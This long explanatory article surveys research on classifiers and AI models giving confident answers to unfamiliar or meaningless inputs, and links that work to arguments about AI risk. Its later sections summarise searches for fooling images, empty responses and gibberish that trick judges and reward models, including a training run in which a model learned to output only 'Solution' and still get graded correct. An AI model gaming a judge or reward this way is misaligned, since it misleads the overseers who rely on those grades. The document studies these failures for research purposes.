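A classifier with an extra class for unfamiliar inputs can still fail far from the data. As an input to a ReLU network moves away from the data in a fixed direction, every class's logit eventually changes linearly, and the network picks the class whose logit has the largest slope. Training on examples of unfamiliar images doesn't ensure that the extra class has the largest slope.

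In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) tested this on noise multiplied by 10,000. With a normal extra class, an average of 20% of the scaled noise passed as familiar for CIFAR-10 and 80% for SVHN, each with an error margin of 20 percentage points over five training runs. Complete failure in one CIFAR-10 run and four SVHN runs, with complete success in the others, would give these results. Whether the extra class works at this distance seems to depend on chance differences between training runs.

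Their remedy is to compute the extra class's logit from the squares of the final features g₁ to g_d:

z_extra = w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + w_d g_d² + b.

Every weight w must be positive, so the model computes it as the exponential of a number that training can adjust freely. The ordinary logits are still weighted sums of the unsquared features, so if the features keep growing, the squared terms must eventually outgrow the logits.

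They proved that as almost any input to a ReLU network grows, the probability of the extra class approaches 1. They assumed a condition similar to the one in the original ReLU theorem, which ensures that at least one feature keeps growing. For other networks, they proved only that no ordinary class's probability approaches 1, so it could still approach 0.9999. With layer normalization, for instance, the squared features are bounded, so the extra class may never become more probable than the others.

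The squared terms can dominate only very far from the training data, as a small example shows. Suppose a classifier has one feature g, and its logits are 5g for class A, 0 for class B and 0.1g² − 10 for the extra class. At g = 2, a typical value for training examples of A, the classifier gives A a probability of 0.99995. At g = 20 the logits are 100, 0 and 30, so the probability of A is even higher. The extra class overtakes A only at about g = 52.

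Training on unfamiliar images can move this crossover closer, and Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 random photographs to do this. The method's main drawback is that it needs such a collection. One can train the whole model from scratch or add the extra class to a finished network, training only the new class's weights for ten passes through the data and then fine-tuning the whole network for ten more. None of the scaled noise passed as familiar for any of the five training sets, and neither did noise moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction.

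### A density model beside the classifier

By 2018, Nguyen and colleagues' idea of using an input's probability density, p(x), to discount confident labels looked less promising. Nalisnick and colleagues had found that deep generative models can assign a higher density to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained to model. Hein and colleagues cited this finding as a reason to change the classifier's training instead of adding a density model.

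Even a correct density can behave this way when there are many dimensions. In a bell curve over 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the squares of a typical sample's values add up to about 3,072, so the sample lies about 55 from the center. But the density at the center is about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical sample. An input of all zeros therefore has a much higher density than any sample one would ever draw, even though it doesn't resemble those samples.

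Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, returned to density models but used a much simpler kind, Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves. These model images less well than deep generative models do, but their behavior far from the data is easy to calculate.

Their model has one mixture for familiar images, p(x|in), and one for a broad collection of other images, p(x|out). If softmax gives class k the probability s_k(x), the combined model's probability is

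p_k(x) = [s_k(x) · p(x|in) + (1/K) · p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + p(x|out)].

This is a weighted average of the softmax probability and 1/K. When the familiar density is much higher, the result is close to the softmax probability. When the other density is much higher, the result is close to 1/K, even if the softmax probability of one class is almost 1. The ranking of the classes stays the same.

The guarantee requires every bell curve in the second mixture to be wider than every one in the first, and Meinke and Hein enforce this throughout training. A wider curve falls off more slowly, so the second density dominates far enough from the training data, and every class's probability approaches 1/K. For any chosen level above 1/K, their theorem also gives an explicit distance beyond which the confidence is below that level. The theorem holds for any classifier, including ReLU networks.

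With many dimensions, the change from confident to unsure can be sudden. Suppose that each mixture is a single bell curve over 3,072 values, centered at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar images and 2 for the others. Typical familiar samples lie about 55 from the center, and the two densities are equal at about 75. One unit closer to the center than that, the familiar density is at least e⁵⁶ times the other, and one unit farther out it is smaller than the other by at least the same factor. The acceptance region closes around the data in this case, but it also contains the all-zero input at the center.

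### Certifying a whole neighborhood

Meinke and Hein's model can also guarantee low confidence throughout a ball around a chosen image. The highest possible familiar density in a ball of radius R comes from assuming that the input is R closer to every center in the first mixture. The lowest possible density of other images comes from assuming that it is R farther from every center in the second. Let b be the first figure divided by the second. With the two kinds of image weighted equally, as in their experiments, no image in the ball can then get a confidence above

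(1 + K·b) / (K·(1 + b)).

For ten classes, a maximum of 11% requires b to be about 0.011 or less.

They calculated the largest such ball around each of 200 uniform noise images and searched inside it for a confident prediction, using 500 gradient steps from each of 50 starting points. For ordinary networks and networks trained with outlier exposure, the search always found an image with higher confidence than the median familiar image. The search succeeded at most 3.5% of the time against ACET, which trains on adversarial noise but has no guarantee. It never succeeded against the combined model, as the proof guarantees.

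The combined model's error rate on familiar images was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's on four of the five datasets. On CIFAR-100 it was 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary network. The model also needs a large collection of other images to train on.

These balls are centered on noise, which is an easy case for the model. Meinke and Hein measure distance relative to how much the training images vary in each direction. Photographs vary mostly in smooth patterns of light and dark, so noise counts as very far away, while a smooth abstract pattern may count as fairly close. The evolved CPPN images could therefore be harder to certify than noise, though the experiments did not include them.

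### Inputs at moderate distance

A guarantee about inputs very far from the data depends on whichever term in the formula grows or fades fastest. Closer to the data, the fitted parts of the model decide the outcome, and the proof may tell us little about them. Rashid and colleagues' results for networks trained on CIFAR-100 show how little the two cases are related. The table gives the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

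| Method | Noise × 10,000 | House numbers | Classrooms | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 71.0% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 0.0% | 82.4% | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 80.7% |
| Normal extra class | 20.0% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 79.4% |
| Extra class with squares | 0.0% | 19.0% | 17.7% | 80.5% |

The Gaussian mixture on features, a detector that fits bell curves to an ordinary network's final features, rejects all the scaled noise but does worse than the ordinary network on every set of photographs. Outlier exposure does better than the ordinary network on house numbers and classrooms but rejects less of the scaled noise than the mixture does. The two extra-class methods do about equally well on photographs, so their advantage there must come mainly from training on unfamiliar images rather than from the squares.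 No method does better than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-100.

Meinke and Hein's results are similar. When they trained on CIFAR-10, the chance that a CIFAR-10 image got higher confidence than a CIFAR-100 image was 87.3% for an ordinary network, 95.3% with outlier exposure and 94.2% with their combined model. Adding the guarantee did not improve on outlier exposure for these photographs.

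Kristiadi and colleagues report that the Bayesian last layer lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%. But it also lowered confidence on familiar images, so the chance that a familiar image scored higher than a house number rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

The usual way to handle unfamiliar inputs is still to apply a threshold to an ordinary classifier's scores, rather than to use one of these designs. As of 2026, the computation that Bayesian methods require still limits their use in large networks. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) still lists overconfidence on unfamiliar data among the obstacles to using deep learning where safety matters. It proposes a network that assigns degrees of belief to sets of classes, so that it can support "cat or dog" without dividing that support between the two.

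## Image-text models, language models and learned judges

Most of the networks described so far are image classifiers with a fixed list of labels. The systems people use in 2026 are mostly transformers with normalization layers, trained on much broader data, and many can reply that an input makes no sense. They handle random noise better than older classifiers, but a search can still find meaningless inputs that they score very highly. Below, "far away" means unfamiliar in content.

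### Matching pictures to captions

CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. One network turns an image into a vector g, and another turns a caption into a vector f. The score for the pair is their cosine similarity,

s = (g · f) / (‖g‖ · ‖f‖),

which lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on the length of either vector. Training raises the score of each image with its own caption relative to its scores with other captions.

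Unlike a softmax probability, a CLIP score depends on only one image and one caption, so an image can score low with every caption. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to score an image of static against the titles of ten famous paintings. The paintings scored about 0.3 with their own titles. The static scored between 0.12 and 0.18 with all ten titles, but 0.28 with the caption "Random noise image". CLIP scores can therefore show that none of the titles fits, and even that the picture is noise.

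This ability disappears when people use CLIP as an ordinary classifier. They usually multiply the scores for a list of captions by about 100 and apply softmax. For the ten scores for static, this gives "Mona Lisa" a probability of about 78%. If the list also contains "Random noise image", that caption gets almost all the probability.

A search can find images that defeat this remedy. Freiberger and colleagues looked for a single image that would match all ten titles by repeatedly raising whichever score was lowest. Starting from random pixels and using gradients, they found an unrecognizable image that scored at least 0.54 with every title, well above the real paintings' scores, but only 0.24 with "Random noise image". An evolutionary search that didn't need the model's weights reached about 0.33, slightly above most of the paintings' scores.

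They also made one image to match 25 ImageNet classes. It scored higher than 99.9% of the real photographs of those classes when both were scored against the photograph's class name. It also outscored 87% of photographs, on average, in the other 975 classes, which the search had not targeted.

Freiberger and colleagues trace this to the "modality gap". CLIP places images and captions in separate parts of the vector space, so even a perfect match scores only about 0.3. A search can find an image whose vector lies closer to the captions, because it isn't limited to the vectors that real pictures produce.

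Some geometry shows how one image can match so many captions. Suppose that n captions all have similarity c to one another. A vector pointing in their average direction then has a similarity to each of them of

√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n).

With c = 0.3, this is 0.61 for ten captions and still 0.55 for a hundred. A new caption that is not a target, but is as similar to the first ten as they are to each other, would score 0.49. All of these scores are far above the 0.3 that a real picture gets, but reaching them requires an image that produces a vector near that direction.

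Shifting the image and caption vectors toward each other defended well against existing fooling images, reducing the share of photographs that the 25-class image outscored from 99.9% to 3.2%. But when Freiberger and colleagues searched for a new fooling image on the altered model, it outscored 63.2% of the photographs. A separate network trained to detect fooling images was 99% accurate, but only on images made by the same method as its training examples. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models that also match images with text, were vulnerable too.

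### Vision-language models and missing evidence

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes its answer, so it can reply that the image is blank. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do so. They paired each of 1,000 questions with the right image, an all-black image, a wrong image of the same general kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. Ten open models, most with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered as if the image fitted the question in 45% to 88% of the cases where it didn't.

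These rates are probably too high, because another language model judged the answers and people who checked a sample found that it flagged too many. The differences between types of image are still informative. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model with the lowest overall rate, rejected questions about a real photograph of the wrong thing more often than questions about a black image. It answered 74% of the questions about a black image, 38% of those about a wrong image of the same kind and 24% of those about a wrong image of a different kind.

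Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. Training pairs each question with an image that contains the answer, so the loss never measures what the model does with a blank image. The loss also does little to train the model to use the image when the answer is easy to guess from the question. The best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model that uses them, but the difference is only the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 90% of the time and the image always determines the answer, ignoring the image raises the average loss by 0.33. If the answer is "yes" 99% of the time, the increase is only 0.06.

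They then retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples to decline whenever the image was blank or wrong. The first three columns of figures show how often it answered as if the image were right, and the last shows how often it failed to answer when the image was right. These results come from a separate set of questions, so the first row differs slightly from the figures above.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Right image, no answer |
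|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Right and black images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| All four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

More training on valid images made the problem much worse. Adding black images to the training solved the problem for black images but did almost nothing for wrong images. Training on all four kinds reduced the overall rate to 6%, but the model then refused to answer more than a fifth of the valid questions.

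A simple filter did about as well for this model. It used SigLIP to check whether the image and question matched before passing them on. With a strict threshold, it cut the rate to 6% but rejected about a quarter of valid inputs. The rate was also lower for larger models in the same family without retraining, falling from 45% with 7 billion parameters to 39% with 32 billion and 28% with 72 billion.

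*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described details of the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. When the prompt added instructions that evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Similarly, Ahmed and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its rate from 45% to 90%. Such an instruction discourages the model from declining, so it behaves more like a classifier that must choose from a list.

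Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without supplying an image. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered "normal" answers and refusals combined. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model fills in the image that its training data make most likely for the question, and that medical images get into those data because they show something noteworthy. This resembles the drift of image classifiers toward the best constant answer, but here the answer depends on the question, and its wording does not show that it is a default.

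The evidence on images of static, as opposed to missing images, is older and more mixed. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) reports that two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2, usually answered "no" when asked whether an object was present in Gaussian noise. They did far worse on harder questions, such as hypothetical ones. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) reports that models described gradually fewer nonexistent objects as noise replaced the picture. Few published tests cover the leading models of late 2026 on static or fooling images, so it is unclear how much models have improved.

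### Questions reduced to a word or two

Text has no direct counterpart to static with normal pixel values, but one can turn a sensible sentence into nonsense by deleting words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, called their version of this input reduction. It has three steps:

1. Estimate how much the model's confidence would fall without each word.
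2. Delete the word that matters least.
3. Repeat for as long as the model's answer stays the same.

The search also explored several deletions at each step to find even shorter inputs. In one example, the model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short paragraph. It still gave the right answer when the question was reduced to the word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

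In another example, a paragraph described where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practiced, and the question asked about the Broncos. The method first deleted the word "Broncos" from the question. After that, nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence stayed around 90% for several more deletions.

Feng and colleagues tested three models on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about an image, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened the inputs on the condition that the models' answers stayed the same. The inputs shrank to an average of 2.3, 2.3 and 1.5 words, respectively, and the models lost little confidence.

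On the shortened inputs, people's scores fell from 81 to 32 on questions about paragraphs and from 76% to 41% on questions about images. When Feng and colleagues showed people each shortened input next to one with words deleted at random, neither seemed clearly better to them. Accuracy fell less on contradictory sentences, from 76% to 61%. Some of those inputs may still have contained useful information, or people may have leaned toward "contradiction" when unsure. The paragraph or image also stayed intact, so the model's full input was less strange than the word "did" alone.

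The training loss had never penalized the models for high confidence on fragments, as was also the case with the small sets of pixels that preserve an image's label. Feng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model to spread its probability evenly on shortened inputs while still answering normal ones. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. When they repeated the reduction, the average length of the reduced inputs rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words for questions about paragraphs, but only from 2.3 to 2.9 for questions about images and from 1.5 to 2.2 for sentence pairs.

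These models were small and specialized, and general language models have since replaced them. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, 2026) describes a somewhat similar experiment. Sadi took 142 factual questions and removed the words that identify what each question is about, which is like deleting only "Broncos". The language models asked for clarification in only 34% of cases and answered the rest. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39% to 52%, but the wrong answers were worded no more tentatively than before. Across both versions of the questions, three quarters of the wrong answers contained no expression of doubt.

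This shows that the old problem persists in a mild form. Sadi measured doubt by the wording of the answers rather than by the models' probabilities, and didn't search for the shortest input that would preserve an answer. People also ask incomplete questions in practice, and guessing what they mean is often helpful.

### Nonsense questions and ordinary guessing

Questions can also be grammatical but meaningless, like the 100 in the benchmark BullshitBench. A panel of three language models judges whether each answer clearly rejects the question, partly challenges it or accepts it, according to Steel's directory of AI benchmarks. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began rejecting them more than 70% of the time.

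Arena, which runs public comparisons of AI models, concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense and that size alone doesn't give them this skill. In most model families other than Anthropic's, longer reasoning made detection worse. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues found in *AbstentionBench* (2025) that training models to reason also often makes them worse at declining questions that have no answer. Anthropic's lead in BullshitBench calls for some caution because one of the three judges is a Claude model, although the other two come from competitors.

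Guessing at ordinary factual questions is a different problem. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly in the firm's AA-Omniscience test. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Those questions are clear and have correct answers, so the figures measure whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge, not how it treats an input unlike its training data. How often a model guesses at obscure dates may not predict whether it recognizes static.

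### Judges that accept a colon as an answer

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the answers of other models. The grades often serve as rewards, so the model in training learns to produce whatever the judge grades highly. A confident mistake by the judge then does more harm than a wrong label, because training can reinforce the mistake thousands of times.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding such a case by accident while training a model to solve problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response was right. Partway through training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

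They then tested ten empty responses on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the rest were openings, some in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The questions came from five sets covering mathematics and general knowledge. The table shows how often the judges accepted these responses, first on average and then for the worst combination of response and question set.

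| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, also trained on empty openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did worst when the answer to a high-school mathematics problem was a blank space. All the general-purpose judges in the table could answer "no" and had instructions to do so whenever a solution was unclear or incomplete. Giving a model the option to reject an input therefore doesn't ensure that the model will use it.

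Larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting empty responses. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on real answers barely agreed with people's. The acceptance rate was high for models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, low for those with 7 to 14 billion and high again for those with 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate from 67% to 51% for the largest model, but raised it from 13% to 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

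Leaving the question out of the judge's input helped much more. Qwen2.5-72B then accepted none of the empty responses to grade-school arithmetic problems, down from 88%. When the question is included, the judge may solve the problem itself, find that the reference answer is correct and output "yes" without properly checking the response. On broader reasoning questions, though, removing the question lowered the rate only from 62% to 50%.

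For the last row of the table, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty openings, labeled "no", to 160,000 ordinary graded answers. They made the openings by cutting real solutions off after the first sentence, and none matched the ten test responses. The retrained judge agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. But training on ordinary graded answers alone had already lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1% (the row above), so the empty openings account for only the remaining improvement.

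The near-zero rates also cover only a short, fixed list of responses. Image classifiers that recognized old fooling images often failed when someone searched for new ones, and judges that resist the listed responses may still be fooled by new ones. The newest general-purpose judge in these tests dates from May 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

### Reward models and gibberish

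A reward model gives each response a single number instead of a verdict. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses for which people have chosen the better one. If the two responses get scores r₁ and r₂, the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a training pair, and both are normally readable text. It therefore does not directly train the model to score gibberish low.

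In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for meaningless responses that a reward model scores highly. A language model wrote responses to ordinary requests, and a fixed rule replaced each token with another, turning the text into gibberish. The reward model scored the result, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise the score. The search used only the scores, not the reward model's weights.

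They attacked two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They tried two ways of replacing tokens: decoding the token numbers with another model's vocabulary, and randomly shuffling a single vocabulary. The percentages are the share of responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same request.

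| Response | Llama, mean score | Llama, above GPT-5 | Qwen, mean score | Qwen, above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Search with another vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Search with a shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The lower of the two search results for the Llama model scores 16 points above the GPT-5 average. By the formula, that difference means odds of about ten million to one that people would prefer the gibberish.

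Random tokens scored very low, so these models do penalize typical nonsense. As with CLIP and static, only a search exposed the problem.

The high scores depended on long sequences of tokens. In the attack on the Llama model with another vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues cut the responses off at various points. The first 1,792 tokens scored only about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 scored more than 30. Checking only the opening of each response, or testing only short gibberish, would have missed the problem.

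The experiment shows that such inputs exist and a search can reach them, but ordinary training may be much less likely to find them. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior, and Zhang and colleagues turned that penalty off. They also scrambled the tokens, which turned the model's normal sentences into gibberish from the start. Before the search, responses scrambled with the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18 on the Llama model. But the run in which Zhao and colleagues' model learned to write only "Solution" had no such scrambling, and nobody was trying to fool the judge.

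## What the evidence says about conservative concepts

Marking the word "Solution" as a correct answer does little harm in a training experiment. Some researchers expect much more harm from a more capable system that pursues a learned concept as its goal, if the concept also covers strange cases nobody intended. In this section, "far away" means unfamiliar in content, except in discussions of balls and volumes, where it means a large distance.

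### From open boundaries to AI risk

The best-known example comes from a dispute between the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using the result as the goal of more capable machines. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence with that goal might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, because it could make far more of those than of smiling people. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, which would be enough for 7 × 10²¹ smileys if each took a million atoms.

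The argument behind the example has five steps:

1. Training fixes a concept only near its examples. Many rules agree on the examples and disagree elsewhere.
2. The ordinary training loss does not reward a narrow boundary, so the learned rule may also accept things far from every example.
3. A system that searches for whatever scores highest under the rule can leave the familiar region.
4. What it finds there may lack what people cared about. In the training pictures the smiles belonged to happy people, but the rule may require only the smile.
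5. If the system can produce what it found on a large scale and nobody can stop it, the result is a catastrophe.

Of these steps, the one about search has the strongest experimental support, since searches have found meaningless inputs that score very highly in image classifiers, caption-matching models and reward models. It is less clear how wide the learned rules are, because networks often lose confidence on typical unfamiliar images, and reward models give random tokens very low scores. But the argument only requires that a search can find a strange input that scores highly, even if typical ones don't.

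Whether the result lacks what people cared about depends partly on how the classifier was trained. People see nothing recognizable in most high-scoring static, but searches on adversarially trained classifiers sometimes produce recognizable dogs. The last step depends on how much power AI systems get and how well people oversee them, so experiments on classifiers provide no evidence about it.

Hibbard replied in 2006 that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognize expressions more accurately than people do and would certainly not misclassify molecular smileys. This assumes that a classifier that is accurate on ordinary cases will also be accurate on inputs found by a search, but experiments with newer image classifiers give that assumption little support. Requiring a happy voice and posture as well as a smile would make the search harder, but a single unrecognizable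 image has matched ten different captions at once.

### What a narrower concept would change

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why optimizers produce such results. If an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Suppose an AI learns the concept "screwdriver" from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make screwdrivers. If the concept doesn't specify size, the AI may make extremely tiny ones because they are cheaper to make.

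Adding negative examples helps only if they resemble the inputs the search will find. These inputs are edge cases, which training sets usually represent poorly.

Yudkowsky's burrito example shows how a narrow concept might avoid this problem. An AI sees five burritos and five other things and has to make a sixth burrito. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might allow botulinum toxin, since none of the negative examples contained it. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin to the negative examples might still allow ricin, and adding one with ricin might still allow radioactive iodine. A narrow rule would stay close to what the five good burritos have in common. Since none of them is poisonous, the rule would exclude poisons without anyone having to list them.

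The rule still has to allow a sixth burrito that differs from the first five in its exact arrangement of molecules. It is also unclear which shared features the rule should require. If all five burritos contained beans, a narrow enough rule would reject a burrito without them. Caution usually leads to rejecting some valid inputs. The vision-language model that learned to decline unsuitable images also declined many valid questions.

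A narrow concept of smiling might require a real human head that is feeling pleasure. Yudkowsky doesn't consider this a solution, because the AI could still give everyone heroin, but it is closer to what people want than molecular smileys are. He suggests applying the same idea to plans. To make a burrito, an AI should prefer buying and cooking ingredients over using nanomachines, and it could flag any unusual step for a person to check.

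He also warns that a strong enough search might find something dangerous even inside a simple, narrow concept. The density models illustrate the problem, since they closed the boundary around the data but still accepted an all-zero input.

### Boundaries around causes

A poisonous burrito and a safe one can look identical in a photograph, so no boundary in the space of images, however narrow, can separate them. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the boundary should enclose the things in the world that cause the images.

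Taylor and colleagues work through a similar case, in which an AI has to put a sandwich in a room. Its training data come from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. A printed picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a deceived person would produce the same data as a real sandwich. One possible remedy is to score states of the world as the AI's own model represents them:

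U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

G is a state that certainly contains a sandwich, and φ reduces a state to a short list of features. The score is highest when the features of the state S match those of G. If the AI picks features that help it predict future observations, the fake should get a lower score, since moving the camera would reveal the paper.

This fails if the AI connects its own sensors to a simulation, which can make every future observation match what a real sandwich would produce. Taylor and colleagues suggest that restricting features to change slowly might help. Just before the AI enters the simulation, it could still look around and see that there is no sandwich, so that state should have different features from G. If the features can only change slowly, they should still be different just after the AI enters. Taylor and colleagues say the idea needs more theoretical and experimental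 work.

Almost all the experiments on unnatural inputs concern boundaries around images or text, rather than around the things they represent. This limitation matters less for a judge that grades written answers, because it grades the text itself. But a system that acts in the world could have a perfectly narrow concept of photographs of smiling people and would still accept a staged one.

### How much of a large ball gets a confident label

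The theorem by Hein and colleagues makes the idea of an open boundary precise for ReLU networks. If its condition on the slopes holds, then for almost every input x, the network's confidence at αx tends to 1 as α grows. Confident labels therefore cover almost all of a large enough ball.

Let c(x) be the confidence at x and t any threshold below 1. Let S(R) be the share of the ball of radius R around the origin in which c(x) is above t. We can draw a random point from that ball by drawing a random point z from the unit ball and multiplying it by R, so S(R) is the probability that c(Rz) is above t.

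For almost every z, there is some finite radius r(z) beyond which the confidence along its ray stays above t. This radius can be enormous if z lies close to a tie between two classes. But because it is finite for almost every z, the probability that r(z) is larger than R falls to zero as R grows. Therefore

S(R) ≥ 1 − P(r(z) > R) → 1.

The result covers all labels together. For a single label, the share of the ball tends to the share of directions in which that class eventually has the highest score. That share is half for each class in a two-class linear classifier, but it may be zero for some classes in a network with many classes.

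The theorem doesn't determine how fast this happens, but a simple case gives an idea. A two-class linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, no constant term and a weight vector of length 1 is at least 99% confident when its logits differ by 4.6 or more in either direction. At a random point in a ball of radius R, the difference approximately follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of R/55.

| Radius of the ball | Share with at least 99% confidence |
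|---|---|
| 55 | Less than 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% |

An all-white CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55, so this classifier almost never reaches that confidence within the ordinary range but almost always does far outside it. Doubling the weights would halve all the radii in the table.

With so many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. Only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the volume are more than 1% of the radius below the surface. The result is therefore evidence about inputs at a distance of about R, and provides almost none about those closer in.

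The theorem has limited relevance to the argument about AI risk because pixel values have a maximum and any real arrangement of matter is finite. The proof also doesn't cover networks with layer normalization, such as most transformers.

An optimizer maximizes the score, not the distance from the training data. If the score is a raw logit and the inputs are unbounded, moving away from the data is often an easy way to raise it. If the score is a softmax probability, moving farther gains almost nothing once the probability reaches 0.9999. If the inputs are bounded, the highest-scoring input could be anywhere within the bounds.

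Volume is also a poor guide to what a search can find. Gibberish that a reward model scores highly must be rare, since random tokens score so low, yet a search found it reliably. A confident label on a distant input also does no harm if nothing produces that input. The theorem supports the claim that ordinary training can leave boundaries open, but only experiments can show that optimizers exploit this.

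### Penalizing volume

If wide acceptance regions are the problem, training could penalize their width directly. *Ambiguity Detection* proposed this in March 2018, and *Open-Category Classification* is a longer version of the proposal. The classifier can answer "unknown", and training minimizes

classification loss + complexity penalty + volume penalty.

The volume penalty rises with V, the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to a known class. The complexity penalty keeps the region these inputs occupy from shrinking to a list of the training examples. If enough new examples fall just outside the region, the classification loss outweighs the volume penalty and the region expands to include them.

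A reader considered multiplying the classification loss by V but realized that the terms have to be added, because a classifier could make the product zero by answering "unknown" to everything.

The main difficulty is measuring V. There are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, color images of 32 by 32 pixels, too many to check. Random sampling doesn't help much. If a million random images all come out as "unknown", the usual 95% upper limit on V is about 3 in a million. A region a tenth that size would still contain more than 10⁷³⁹¹ images.

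Volume is also extremely sensitive to width. Making a region 1% wider in each of 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion. V is usually so small that it would be lost to rounding when added to the loss, so the proposal needs a function that turns it into a usable penalty. A logarithm is one choice, but it still requires an estimate of V.

For some models, it is easy to calculate the share of all possible images that the model accepts. A decision tree that accepts an image whenever a particular pixel is in the upper half of its range accepts exactly half of them, and one can add up the shares for more complicated trees in the same way. For neural networks, *Open-Category Classification* suggests first compressing each image into a much shorter list of features with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from such a list. One could then probe outward in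 this smaller space to find the edges of each class. The interior hardly matters because most of the volume is near the edge.

The resources required still rise exponentially with the number of features. Compression also means that a penalty in feature space can't separate a strange image from a familiar one if both have the same features. According to the proposal, the compressed space must have room for unfamiliar inputs outside the known classes. Model metamers show that the features of ordinary classifiers can fall far short of this requirement.

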